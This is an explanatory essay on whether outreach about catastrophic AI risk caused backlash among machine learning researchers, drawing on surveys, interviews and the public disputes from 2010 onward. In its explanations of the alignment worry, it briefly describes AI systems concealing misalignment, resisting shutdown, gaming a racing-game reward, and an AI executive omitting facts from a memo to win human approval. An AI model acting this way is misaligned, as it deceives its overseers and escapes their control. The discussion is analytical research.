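# Backlash Against AI Risk Outreach Among AI Researchers

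## What counts as outreach and as backlash

Since about 2010, people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe have tried to persuade AI researchers to share that fear. Some researchers were persuaded. Others responded with irritation or ridicule, and some organised against the people warning them. One explanation is that the warnings, or their tone, caused this hostility by turning researchers who would otherwise have stayed neutral into opponents. Another is that these researchers already disagreed for their own reasons, and the warnings only prompted them to say so. The word "backlash" assumes the first explanation, so it should be used carefully.

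### The people involved

Outreach targets machine learning researchers, who design and study computer systems that learn from data, in universities and companies. Surveys usually identify them by their publications. For example, for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) wrote to 3,030 people with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences, and 524 answered.

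The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and advocates who work to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to try to do as much good as possible. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), effective altruism steered a lot of money and talent into early AI safety research. Transformer also reports that when *Big Picture AI Safety* asked 17 experts in the field a standard list of questions, their main complaints about their own community were that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was insular.

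AI ethics researchers study harms that AI systems already do, such as bias, surveillance and labour exploitation.

These categories overlap. Many people in the AI safety community publish at machine learning conferences, and the researchers who answered Zhang and colleagues' survey ranked mass surveillance and bias in criminal justice among the issues that most need careful management. The word "safety" is also broad. Zhang and colleagues described AI safety to their respondents as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what the operator intends. A researcher can want much more safety work in this sense and still think talk of human extinction is absurd.

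### The worry and the ways of spreading it

Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure, rather than programming their behaviour line by line. The measure only approximates what the developers want, so a system may learn to pursue something that matches their wishes during training but not elsewhere. The problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend is called alignment. In a weak system, misalignment is a nuisance that people notice and fix. A system much more capable than people might hide the mismatch, and it would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it could not achieve its goals while off. If it succeeded, humans might die out or permanently lose control of their future. The risk of such an outcome is called existential risk. People who believe in this risk disagree widely about its size. Eliezer Yudkowsky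 is among the most pessimistic. He wrote in TIME magazine in 2023, as quoted by Transformer, that if somebody builds a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expects that "every single member of the human species and all biological life on Earth dies".

Outreach is any deliberate attempt, private or public, to make AI researchers take catastrophic AI risk seriously. Much of it is conversation. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Marius Hobbhahn (2022) counted between 100 and 200 conversations during his studies in Tübingen, most of them with PhD students. He also gave talks, helped start a reading group, and presented a poster inviting questions about AI safety at two gatherings of roughly 150 and 200 doctoral students. Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, combined outreach with research. For *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*,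 Gates cold-emailed eleven researchers, paid them for their time, and laid out reasons to worry about long-term AI risks in video calls of 40 to 60 minutes.

Interviews of this kind then became material for talks. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, hosted a seminar on more than 70 of them, with a reading list that included a Vox article, Stuart Russell's *Human-Compatible* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. In a recorded talk, Gates made the case for existential risk before discussing the interviews, and invited others to give that opening part themselves without attribution. Advocates also compared their materials. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, researchers judged a set of essays and talks and rated a series by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt highest.

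Books, open letters and op-eds can reach a much wider audience than conference workshops, which reach a few dozen specialists at a time. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) became a New York Times best-seller, and in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky addressed his TIME essay to the general public, but AI researchers read magazines too, and a researcher who learns about the field's supposed dangers from a magazine may react quite differently from one who hears about them from a colleague at a conference.

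### Four things that go by one name

Backlash is opposition that arises in response to outreach and would have been weaker without it. The term covers four things that need different evidence.

In the mildest form of backlash, a researcher objects to the alarm or the salesmanship but may not dispute the argument itself. Most people Hobbhahn spoke to disliked alarmism, and he likens being the target of someone bent on convincing you to a visit from Jehovah's Witnesses. He also found most people more open to the concerns than he had expected. Someone can be annoyed by a pitch and still move towards its conclusion, so a complaint is poor evidence that anyone's estimate of the risk went down.

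A more serious form of backlash is a hardened belief, where the researcher comes away thinking catastrophe less likely than before, or dismissing it with more confidence. This is an example of the backfire effect, in which a message moves a person's belief in the opposite direction to the one intended. Researchers dispute how often this happens, and Nyhan (2021), in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, argues that later research and press coverage exaggerated its role. Showing that it happened requires knowing the person's view both before and after the message, and anecdotes seldom include both. Public statements are also an uncertain guide to what a person believes. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* separates the attitude a person holds from the one they express, and derives apparent backfire in expressed attitudes from two motives,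 a wish to speak authentically and a dislike of seeming extreme. On that account, a researcher could speak more harshly about AI risk than they did last year without having changed their mind.

Researchers can come to dislike people who warn about AI risk without changing their own estimate of the risk. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at one in fifty both before and after a heated panel discussion, but now thinks the people predicting catastrophe are cranks and advises students to avoid them. When this kind of dislike grows between two camps, it is called affective polarization, whether or not their beliefs also move apart. "Polarization" alone means that views in a population move apart toward opposed positions. Dislike matters in practice even if nobody's probabilities change because, as Hobbhahn points out, academics who will never work on AI safety still review its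 papers and make decisions about its funding.

Organised counter-action means campaigns, lobbying, rival open letters and funding, and it can grow without anyone changing their mind. In 2009 Iowa's supreme court legalised same-sex marriage, and the next year voters removed three of the judges, which many news outlets regarded as a classic backlash. *Elite Mobilization* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) compared campaign contributions in Iowa with those in other states and looked at how many voters skipped the judges' part of the ballot. It concludes that the episode fits a campaign by organised opponents of gay rights better than a turn in public opinion. Leading the Future, a political funding network backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, may be an example of organised counter-action in AI. It reports having raised more than $75 million, according to Transformer, and its backers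 had commercial reasons to resist regulation regardless of any outreach to researchers about extinction risk.

Disagreement that existed before the outreach does not fall into any of these categories. Hobbhahn found postdocs and professors the most dismissive of the people he approached, though he warns that he spoke to only a handful. One of his explanations is that they had worked with machine learning for many years and had seen repeated waves of hype fade. Scepticism of that kind formed well before he presented his poster. An interviewer who asks a hundred researchers about extinction for the first time will collect dozens of objections. These will look like reactions to the interviewer, and some may be, but the rest are opinions the researchers already held and nobody had had reason to record.

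Political scientists define backlash more strictly, though they disagree about how. Bishin and colleagues reserve the word for a large, negative and lasting shift in public opinion, which rules out both counter-mobilisation by elites and existing opponents who merely speak up. Mansbridge and Shames, in *Toward a Theory of Backlash*, suggest confining it to acts of coercive power, so that a sincere attempt to argue the other side would not qualify. Zürn and Alter (2020), in *Conceptualising backlash politics*, require a wish to return to an earlier social condition, extraordinary goals and tactics, and entry into mainstream debate. Hardly any dispute among AI researchers would meet all three requirements. The wider definition suits a small profession better, since a few prominent researchers who organise can matter as much as a shift in average opinion. It still excludes existing opponents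 who speak up no more strongly than they would have anyway, which is the most useful of Bishin and colleagues' exclusions.

### An example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, 20 are concerned about catastrophic AI risk before any outreach, 60 are undecided and 20 are dismissive. After a year of talks and dinners, 35 are concerned, 35 are undecided and 30 are dismissive.

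An advocate could call the year a success because 15 more researchers are concerned, and a critic could call it a failure because 10 more are dismissive. The simplest explanation is that 25 undecided people made up their minds, 15 one way and 10 the other, so persuasion, hardening and polarization all happened together. If each concerned researcher scores +1, each undecided one 0 and each dismissive one −1, the average rises only from 0 to 0.05, while the variance, which measures how spread out the views are, rises from 0.40 to about 0.65. The average alone would suggest that almost nothing had changed. The counts also miss a researcher who goes from mildly dismissive in January to scornful by December, and they don't measure whether the two camps can still tolerate each other.

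A second group of 100 starts with the same views but receives no outreach. Over the same year, the number of dismissive members rises from 20 to 25, perhaps because of something in the news or conversations with colleagues. So only 5 of the 10 new dismissals in the first group can be attributed to outreach. That 5 is a net figure, since outreach might have pushed 8 people into dismissal and talked 3 others out of it. The same subtraction applies to the 15 new converts, so an advocate who credits outreach with all of them makes the same mistake as a critic who blames it for all 10 dismissals.

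A study of backlash needs a comparison group, because measuring belief before and after a message is not enough to show that the message caused the change. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, asked 388 people in one experiment and 532 in another to rate their belief in 21 false claims, such as that the British spread Marmite is mostly meat. Some participants then read corrections, and everyone rated the claims again three weeks later. None of the claims backfired more among people who had read the corrections than among those who had not. The claims with the highest backfire rates tended to be those with the least consistent answers from one sitting to the next (the correlations between backfire and reliability were −0.61 and −0.73), so much of the apparent backfire was measurement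 noise. The participants were online workers with no professional stake in the claims, so the result does not settle how a machine learning professor responds to a claim about his own field.

Chance also makes small differences hard to interpret. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between 30% and 25% is about 6.3 percentage points, larger than the difference itself. A study that compared only the final counts would need roughly 1,250 researchers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the usual significance level. Zhang and colleagues, who offered a prize lottery to encourage replies, received 524 responses in total.

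### Four questions for any supposed case

The example yields four questions to put to any episode that someone calls backlash:

1. Did the opposition come after the outreach?
2. Did the opponents cite the outreach?
3. Did those more exposed to it react more?
4. What would have happened without it?

Order in time is the easiest thing to check, and it can rule out backlash. If a researcher mocked the idea of dangerous AI in print before anyone approached him, the approach did not provoke the mockery. But timing cannot prove that outreach caused a dismissal, since all 10 new dismissals in the example came after the outreach and half of them would have come anyway. A dated baseline helps establish what people thought beforehand. UCI News' *Political science study co-authored by UCI debunks idea of public opinion backlash* describes a survey of more than 2,400 people in early June 2013, weeks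 before the US Supreme Court issued two rulings in favour of gay rights. The investigators therefore did not have to rely on anyone's memory of what the public used to think.

An opponent who names a particular essay or talk has at least encountered it, which can't be inferred from timing alone. But people also cite whatever is convenient. The organisations that campaigned against the Iowa judges over the marriage ruling had opposed gay rights before the court ruled. A citation is stronger evidence of backlash when it comes from someone with no earlier record of hostility.

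Comparing people by exposure can also mislead, because people largely choose how exposed they are. Those who join a reading group on AI safety were probably already sympathetic, while a committed sceptic may read every op-ed on the subject to answer it. Recruiting people by cold email and paying them, as in Gates's interviews, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the recipients still decide whether to reply.

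The last question matters most and has the least evidence behind it. For private outreach, someone could answer it by writing to a randomly chosen half of a list of researchers and surveying the whole list a year later. A best-selling book or an essay in TIME can't be tested this way because there is no unexposed group to compare against. Other things also changed while the advocates were talking. Hobbhahn thought his conversations grew easier over the years partly because AI systems had become capable enough for people to picture the danger, and those systems would have improved without him. The same progress could have made other researchers more resistant, because it made their work famous and lucrative and gave them more to lose from anyone who called it a threat.

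## Early charges of alarmism, 2010 to 2018

Critics who call someone an alarmist accuse them of claiming a danger greater than their evidence supports in order to win attention, though a critic may mean only that the evidence is inadequate. People were already dismissing fears about AI when hardly anyone was campaigning to spread them among researchers. In June 2010 the charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) called it a shame that many people laughed off discussion of AI's enormous risks and benefits. The main organisation warning of catastrophe at the time was the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In October 2013 its staff were still running "small pilot projects" to learn what kinds of outreach worked, according to Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013).

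### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

One of the earliest detailed objections came from Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle the range of problems a person can. The institute had helped fund his OpenCog project in 2008, he had held the title of director of research there, and he was still an adviser when he published his criticism.

Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, used the name "Scary Idea" for the belief that anyone who builds advanced AGI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably wipe out humanity. He agreed that AGI could do this in the worst case. What he objected to was the step from "possible" to "highly likely". He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for that step, so he assembled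 one from things he had heard and read:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift into something that had little respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reached a certain level it would quite likely improve itself very fast, in a "hard takeoff", and people would have little hope of stopping it.
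4. A hard takeoff that began from a system without a proof of safety would probably end in one that did not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. Human values have changed over time and already take many forms, which suggested to him that they are robust. He thought a hard takeoff very unlikely until some system had obviously shown the intelligence of a very clever human, and he expected fairly gradual progress towards that point. He had no strong sense of how a takeoff would end if it began from a system that seemed friendly but had not been proven so. He also doubted that anyone could prove it, because the proof would depend on current physics, which physicists may revise, and because nobody knows how to define "friendliness" as a mathematically precise goal. He preferred to build simple systems, such as artificial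 toddlers and robot butlers, study their behaviour, and then decide whether to go on.

That plan is safe only if Goertzel was right that progress would be gradual. If a hard takeoff can begin from an early system, the experiments could cause the catastrophe, and he acknowledged that believers in the Scary Idea would say so. The two sides disagreed about a forecast that neither could test in 2010.

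Goertzel wrote because of the reaction to a post about his own project. People influenced by the institute filled the comments with hopes that the project would fail. One told him that going ahead without being completely sure it was safe meant "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel thought this person probably had no direct tie to the institute, but he received similar messages from others, some by private email. He replied that by the same reasoning, anyone who held back beneficial AGI was killing his grandmother.

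Hostile messages provoked a public reply and may well have sharpened it, but there is little sign that they changed what Goertzel believed. He was already building the systems his critics feared, and had already published an alternative to Yudkowsky's scheme for giving an AI human values. The quarrel did not end relations either. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) opened a public exchange between Goertzel and Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, by listing points of agreement.

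In *MIRI strategy*, a discussion from about 2013 on LessWrong, the online forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, one participant claimed that most AGI researchers had come to accept that a powerful self-modifying system could be dangerous, and differed only over how likely this was. The participant said that researchers had proposed safer designs of their own, and complained that MIRI had not engaged with any of them. A calmer tone would not have resolved this complaint, which was about being ignored rather than being frightened or insulted.

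### Polite questions and scornful answers

Some researchers dismissed AI risk even when a stranger asked them about it politely, so rudeness can't explain every early dismissal. In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong user, began emailing academics about the risks of AI. In his template, reproduced in *Interview Series On Risks From AI*, he addressed the recipient as a noted expert and asked permission to publish the answers. He asked, among other things, for the probability of human extinction as a result of "badly done AI". AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected some of the replies in *Kruel AI Interviews*. Brandon Rohrer answered less than 1%, Tim Finin gave 0.001, and Pat Hayes wrote: "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." AI Impacts describes its selection as arbitrary, so these replies don't show how common each view was.

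Kruel's wording may have invited some of the scorn. He defined "badly done" as an AGI that could modify itself and was "not provably non-dangerous". By that definition, any self-modifying AGI without a proof of safety was bad work, though few engineers prove that their products are harmless. Someone made a similar complaint in an old revision of the *Interview Series On Risks From AI* page, saying that Kruel had taken no care to avoid questions that would produce "maximum disdain". Even so, this was a single email, and Hayes was probably not neutral before he opened it.

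The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price argued in the New York Times that the possible dangers of machines smarter than people deserved study. Dechter (2013) responded in *Is AI scary?*, a post on a research laboratory's blog, that he was "not remotely worried". He had spent many months toiling over an AI algorithm, and he thought his pessimism about progress was informed by that work. Over the next five years, researchers repeatedly made the same argument, that people who build these systems know how badly they work.

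### Musk, Puerto Rico and Mars

The audience for warnings grew suddenly in 2014. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared that year, Elon Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon, and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end the human race. Neither man was an AI researcher, and both could easily get press coverage.

The Future of Life Institute tried a quieter approach. At the start of 2015 it brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico with people worried about where the technology was heading, and it kept the press out so that participants could speak freely. The open letter that followed called for research on making AI robust and beneficial, and did not predict doom. Prominent AI researchers signed it, and Musk funded a programme of research grants.

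A moderate request evidently appealed to people who would not have signed a prediction of disaster. Some may have been worried already. Scott Alexander's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who shared the worry, as saying that some senior colleagues who had never expressed concern in public privately thought the field should take the issue very seriously. Russell was trying to win colleagues over, and because the conversations were private, nobody can check how many people he meant. If he was right, though, public statements from this period make the field look more dismissive than it was.

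Closing the conference to journalists did not stop the coverage that Musk and Hawking were already receiving. Within two months, Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, answered them in an interview published by Splinter, *The case against killer robots*, which Robohub listed under the same title on 27 February 2015. Speaking as one of those "shipping AI technology", Ng said he saw no realistic path from their current work to the disasters that Musk and Hawking described. He became better known for a comparison that he repeated on stage in March 2016: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

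Ng's comparison is about priorities. He accepted that robots might one day be intelligent enough to worry about, but he expected them to take people's jobs much sooner. Overpopulation on Mars can wait because settlers will have plenty of time to deal with it. Whether the same holds for AI depends on how much warning people would get and how long a solution would take. If alignment needs thirty years of research, researchers have ten years to spare if dangerous systems are forty years away, but they are already ten years late if the systems are twenty years away. Other sceptics argued that nobody can do useful safety research on machines whose design is still unknown.

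The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, gave its annual "Luddite" award to alarmists who predicted an AI apocalypse, among whom it counted Musk and Hawking. The label fitted Musk poorly, since the original Luddites smashed textile machinery and he was funding AI research. The foundation promotes technological innovation, and its award is weak evidence of what AI researchers thought.

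### The dispute over Etzioni's poll

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, polled distinguished researchers whom the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had named fellows. He asked when they thought we would achieve superintelligence, which Bostrom defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Most who replied put it decades away, and others said it would never come. Etzioni concluded in *MIT Technology Review* that the experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity.

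Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, but had drawn a conclusion about whether it was dangerous. Bostrom had not claimed that it was close. A fellow who expected it in forty years would have given Etzioni the same answer whether they considered it the most serious problem in the field or a silly subject. Russell and Dafoe also cited an earlier survey in which many experts gave bad outcomes a substantial probability.

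Dafoe and Russell were right that the answers alone did not support Etzioni's conclusion. To get from "decades away" to "not a threat", he also had to assume that a danger decades away is not worth worrying about yet. Many of the fellows may have accepted that assumption, but he had not asked them. His poll did count against the cruder belief that the people building AI expected it to outsmart everyone soon, which a newspaper reader could easily have picked up from Musk.

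Etzioni went further two years later, in a confrontation with the writer Sam Harris. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers*, a blog post of June 2018, quotes the New York Times account. The roboticist Rodney Brooks urged Etzioni on, and he went onto the stage and criticised Harris for three minutes. He argued that current systems were so limited that it made no sense to spend so much time on superintelligence. He said that the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the worry was "very much a fringe argument". Russell was an obvious counterexample, as Etzioni knew from their exchange in 2016.

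According to the blog post, such scenes occur because machine learning researchers see themselves as scientists and are likely to scoff when philosophers call their science dangerous. If this one writer's impression is correct, a philosopher could have made the case in the mildest terms and still met resistance. The post proposed that safety researchers work on problems they could test in existing machine learning systems.

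### What researchers thought worried people had misunderstood

In a 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, and what the most important misunderstandings were. Grace (2017), who worked on the survey, reports that 118 people answered the first question on a five-point scale and 74 of them also wrote an explanation. Most attributed the concerns largely to misunderstanding, though Grace points out that someone could say this and still be concerned.

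Grace sorted the written answers into categories and thought the three at the top of her list expressed a single view. According to this view, the public sees a few impressive results and assumes there are many more, when those few are a large part of everything AI can do. These respondents also said that AI systems need very well-specified problems and often fail when a problem changes slightly, and that human-level AI must be extremely far off because nobody knows how to build general intelligence. Other respondents wrote about unemployment, or about AI ruling over people or fighting them. Grace, who was worried about AI risk herself, tentatively concluded from the technical criticism that general AI was probably further away than she had thought.

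She also suspected that the respondents had misunderstood some of the people they were correcting. Her impression was that AI researchers often assume nobody should worry about something decades before it is likely to happen, so they infer that a worried person expects dangerous AI soon, and they explain why it is not coming soon. Etzioni's 2016 argument also does not address people who worry about dangerous AI that may be decades away.

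The survey question was too broad to show whose misunderstanding the respondents had in mind. As Grace notes, "people's concerns" covered both reporters' fears of killer robots and Russell's worry about systems that optimise for only some of the things that matter. Russell's worry is the alignment problem, which does not depend on robots being hostile, so a researcher who wrote that the public had seen too many films might not have disputed it.

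### "Please don't waste my valuable time"

The fullest complaint about outreach itself from these years dates from May 2017. A LessWrong user had read an answer on a question-and-answer site by someone who claimed to work in AI and thought a superhuman system could wipe people out only if an insane human ordered it to. The user wrote that the "mind-boggling stupidity" of such views made him want to scream, and asked how to raise awareness among the public and future AI researchers. In the discussion that followed, *To play devil's advocate is increasing everyone's appreciation of the risk*, a commenter who claimed to be a "representative AI researcher" answered, "please don't waste my valuable time and the time of my colleagues". The commenter posted anonymously as "username2", and another user doubted that the commenter was a researcher.

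Among other complaints, the commenter said that the advocates set out to dominate discussion in various forums, attracted talented people who could have been building AI, and spread ideas that served to justify activism that held back progress. Like Goertzel with his grandmother, the commenter turned the moral accusation back on the advocates, arguing that if AGI would cure disease, anyone able to build it who worked on existential risk instead was responsible for the deaths that occurred during the delay.

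The commenter's disbelief came from reading *Superintelligence*, whose arguments they found "hand-wavey", and from managing software development for safety-critical systems, where almost nothing works the first time. They expected that an AI that tried to improve itself would crash or get stuck in a loop until a human fixed it. They compared preparing for a runaway AI at that point to designing safety equipment in the 17th century for huge passenger balloons, which would have been useless once people flew in aeroplanes. They asked for an experiment that would run a design AGI researchers actually use in a simulated world containing fake escape routes, to see whether it tried to escape.

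Another user cited an OpenAI system that was trained on a racing game and collected points instead of trying to win the race. The commenter replied that this was merely a bug, and that companies already deal with bugs through testing, insurance and liability law. The other user thought the same fault in a much more powerful system could do irreversible damage. They agreed about what had happened in the game but disagreed about whether it revealed anything about systems that did not yet exist, and more politeness on LessWrong would not have resolved that disagreement.

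Much of the opposition predated the campaigns that people later blamed for it. Goertzel, Hayes and Dechter had rejected the idea in writing before Bostrom published his book or Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon, and Ng and the anonymous commenter later gave much the same technical reasons. Alarm in the press probably did affect which claims the sceptics answered. Ng discussed killer robots and Etzioni discussed how soon superintelligence would arrive because the public had been hearing about those subjects, and neither subject required them to address Russell's worry about badly specified goals. A researcher who knew the debate only from such exchanges could have rejected AI risk for years without considering Russell's argument.

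## Researchers who felt preached at or pressured

Someone who fears an AI catastrophe can explain to an AI researcher why some people are worried and leave the researcher to judge. They can also try to persuade the researcher that the worry is correct, recruit them to work on the problem, or blame them for making it worse. One advocate may do all of this in half an hour, and complaints about outreach often don't distinguish between these approaches. But a researcher could enjoy the explanation and still resent a stranger who tells them to change jobs.

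Researchers seem to have responded to explanations of AI risk mostly with curiosity. Advocates lost some credibility when they pressed hard, and the researchers they tried to recruit more often did nothing than got angry. The clearest accounts of hostility involve blame, though only a few people have described it firsthand. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the advocates, who saw only the researchers willing to talk to them.

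### Explaining and persuading

Marius Hobbhahn began by trying to convince academics that AI safety mattered and that they should consider working on it. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, he writes that he stopped partly because one conversation rarely changes anyone's life, so most of his discussions felt like failures. Assuming he was right had also made him less willing to engage with questions and criticism. He switched to explaining why some people are worried, and people responded better. He thinks listeners feel freer to draw their own conclusions from an explanation than from a sales pitch. This resembles what psychologists call reactance, the urge to resist a message that threatens one's freedom to choose, but Hobbhahn did not test for it. He also had more practice and a more senior position by the time he changed his approach, which may explain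 some of the improvement.

People also took Hobbhahn less seriously when he opened with existential risk. Some suspected a "Pascal's mugging", an argument that uses an enormous stake to demand action on a tiny probability, and others thought he was trying to look good. He sympathised, as he is sceptical himself when someone says that fertiliser overuse will cause human extinction, because he can't think of a detailed way for it to happen. Researchers who can't picture how AI could kill everyone have a similar reason for doubt, which a description of the mechanism might remove but a gentler tone would not.

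Hobbhahn had more success when he started from a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see what is going on inside an AI system, or how systems fail on data unlike their training data. In his replies to readers on LessWrong, he said that many of the conversations still got to extinction after 30 minutes of back and forth, and that admitting that experts were uncertain was clearly more persuasive than "We're all gonna die". One reader pointed out that his own poster mentioned "catastrophic outcomes" from AI more powerful than people. Hobbhahn had kept the alarming claim in his outreach, but mostly raised it later and with less certainty.

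Leaving out existential risk altogether can cause misunderstandings. Hobbhahn often met people who thought AI safety meant fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI, and another reader warned that such confusions would persist if advocates avoided the subject. An advocate may get a researcher to agree that AI systems should cope better with unfamiliar data, then be surprised when the researcher objects to a petition about extinction.

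Hobbhahn's impression was that postdocs and professors were the most dismissive, which may have had several causes besides their experience of hype. Their status depended on their current field, which gave them a motive to carry on as they were, and they had more power and experience than Hobbhahn, who was a student. He also met professors who seemed intrigued. When a reader asked which senior academics had taken him seriously, he said it seemed to depend strongly on whether they expected AI to transform the world soon, but that his sample was too small to generalise from.

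He is similarly cautious in explaining why the conversations became easier. He cites progress in AI, but says he may also have improved his pitch, gained trust by becoming a doctoral student, or lowered his standards for a good conversation. He thinks the AI safety community had also learned to explain the risk more rigorously, and that he could now cite academics with some standing who took it seriously.

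Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, saw a similar change in how researchers responded to the idea of AGI. *$20k in bounties for AI safety public materials* (2022), an announcement by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, quotes him as saying that ten or twelve years earlier people in the field would "roll their eyes and just walk away", and that fewer did so every year. Legg was describing reactions to the idea of AGI, which many researchers found ridiculous whether or not anyone called it dangerous, so some of the scorn for early warnings about AGI was probably aimed at the idea itself.

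### What happened after 97 interviews

Vael Gates selected researchers more systematically. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates conducted 97 interviews in February and March 2022. Gates picked 92 of the interviewees at random from submissions to the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and found the other five through outside recommendations. The eleven researchers whom Gates cold-emailed and paid were among these interviewees. Random selection kept Gates from approaching only likely sympathisers, but the people invited did not have to take part, and nobody tracked the later opinions of those who didn't.

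Gates asked the researchers what excited and worried them about AI, and when they expected systems that could do every current human job. Gates then presented two arguments for concern. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, which is the alignment problem. The second was that they will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off or limiting them. As an illustration, Gates described an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people. If it needed human approval for its plans, it might write a memo that left out whatever would make a human refuse.

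Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, 55 said at some point that it was valid. At least 18 of those 55 also called it invalid in the same conversation, which suggests that many were thinking aloud rather than defending a fixed position. Those who disagreed gave reasons unrelated to Gates's manner, including that developers would solve such problems in the normal course of their work, that tests would catch them, and that nobody would give a system such a badly designed goal. Seventeen people were more worried about misuse of AI. The people Hobbhahn had spoken to likewise found government surveillance with AI much more plausible than a system going wrong by accident.

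Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees and was surprised when 82 replied. Researchers who had felt lectured during an hour-long interview would presumably have been less willing to reply. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% said it had led them to take new action at work.

Gates asked only whether the interview had a lasting effect on respondents' beliefs, in either direction, so the 51% who said yes could include researchers who left convinced that AI risk was nonsense. Of the 47 respondents who had called the alignment argument valid, 45% reported a lasting effect. Among the other 35, nearly all of whom had rejected it, the figure works out at 60%. Gates and a colleague who analysed the interviews thought that unconvinced people had found the discussion intellectually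 interesting. Some may also have accepted the argument later, and others may have become more opposed to it. The answers don't show which of these happened, so the interviews do not rule out a backfire effect.

Some interviewees showed signs of moving towards concern. Thirty people said at some point that AGI would never happen, but nine of them also estimated when it might. Gates checked four of the nine and found that each had given the denial before the estimate. Gates also asked some interviewees whether they had changed their minds about anything during the conversation. Of the 58 whose answers were recorded, 24 said yes, 22 said no and the rest were ambiguous. Those who said yes were more likely to report a lasting effect months later (correlation 0.49).

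But Gates usually skipped this question when someone seemed unlikely to be persuaded, especially if they appeared annoyed by the conversation. These omissions are the only clear sign of irritation in the results, and they mean that data are missing for the people most likely to have reacted badly. Someone could search the transcripts for backlash, since 83 of the 97 interviewees agreed to share them anonymously, but a resentful researcher might be among the 14 whose transcripts are not public.

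Gates also found that people who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities and to have a higher h-index, a measure of how many widely cited papers someone has written. This complicates the idea that eminent researchers are the hardest to reach. Age made little difference. The correlation with university rank was moderate (0.37 in absolute value), and Gates did not correct for having tested many correlations, some of which would look strong by chance. Only three of the 97 were full professors, and neither Gates nor Hobbhahn spoke to enough of them to say how professors in general respond.

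People who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were somewhat more sympathetic to the arguments. If earlier outreach had generally put researchers off, one would expect the reverse. But this is only weak evidence against backlash, since these researchers may have looked into the subjects because they were already sympathetic.

Gates thought the interviewer's attitude affected the outcome a good deal. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* compares the interviews to therapy, where the relationship affects how openly people talk, whatever the merits of the arguments. Gates came across as friendly, knew the subject and had some academic standing. Gates also worried that young effective altruists saw researchers as impressionable people much like themselves, when established researchers have worked-out views and need a real dialogue before they will change them. The 97 interviews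 therefore show how researchers responded to a patient, well-qualified interviewer, and a less patient advocate might have had quite different results.

### What researchers disliked about the reading material

Gates and a colleague later asked roughly 28 randomly selected conference authors to rate eight introductions to AI safety. In written comments, the researchers repeatedly said they wanted to hear from AI researchers, to see empirical evidence, and to read writing that was "realistic" rather than "speculative". They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on existential risk or fear. The least popular introductions included an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard and a talk by Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI, both of which effective altruists tend to admire.

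An anonymous commenter concluded that pushing the texts a community's own members like best "can be counterproductive", and that advocates have to consider the goals and tastes of the people they want to persuade. Another commenter interpreted the results differently. Steinhardt's series, the best-liked item, barely mentions alignment and makes no explicit claim about existential risk, so researchers may have preferred it because it contained less that they disagreed with. If so, they objected to "the content itself", and better presentation would not help much.

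Gates agreed that the items differed in content as well as presentation, so their ratings cannot settle the argument. A third commenter suggested showing researchers the same articles under different authors' names. If they disliked an essay less when they thought an eminent machine learning researcher had written it, some of their resistance would be to the author. Gates thought status was important but doubted there would be enough time, money and access to researchers to run the test.

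Gates and the colleague also did not find that any of the material made researchers less concerned. They asked how much people liked each item, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was, but not whether it had changed their minds. Finding that out would require assigning readings at random and measuring beliefs, as a later experiment on 111 experts did.

### Recruiting

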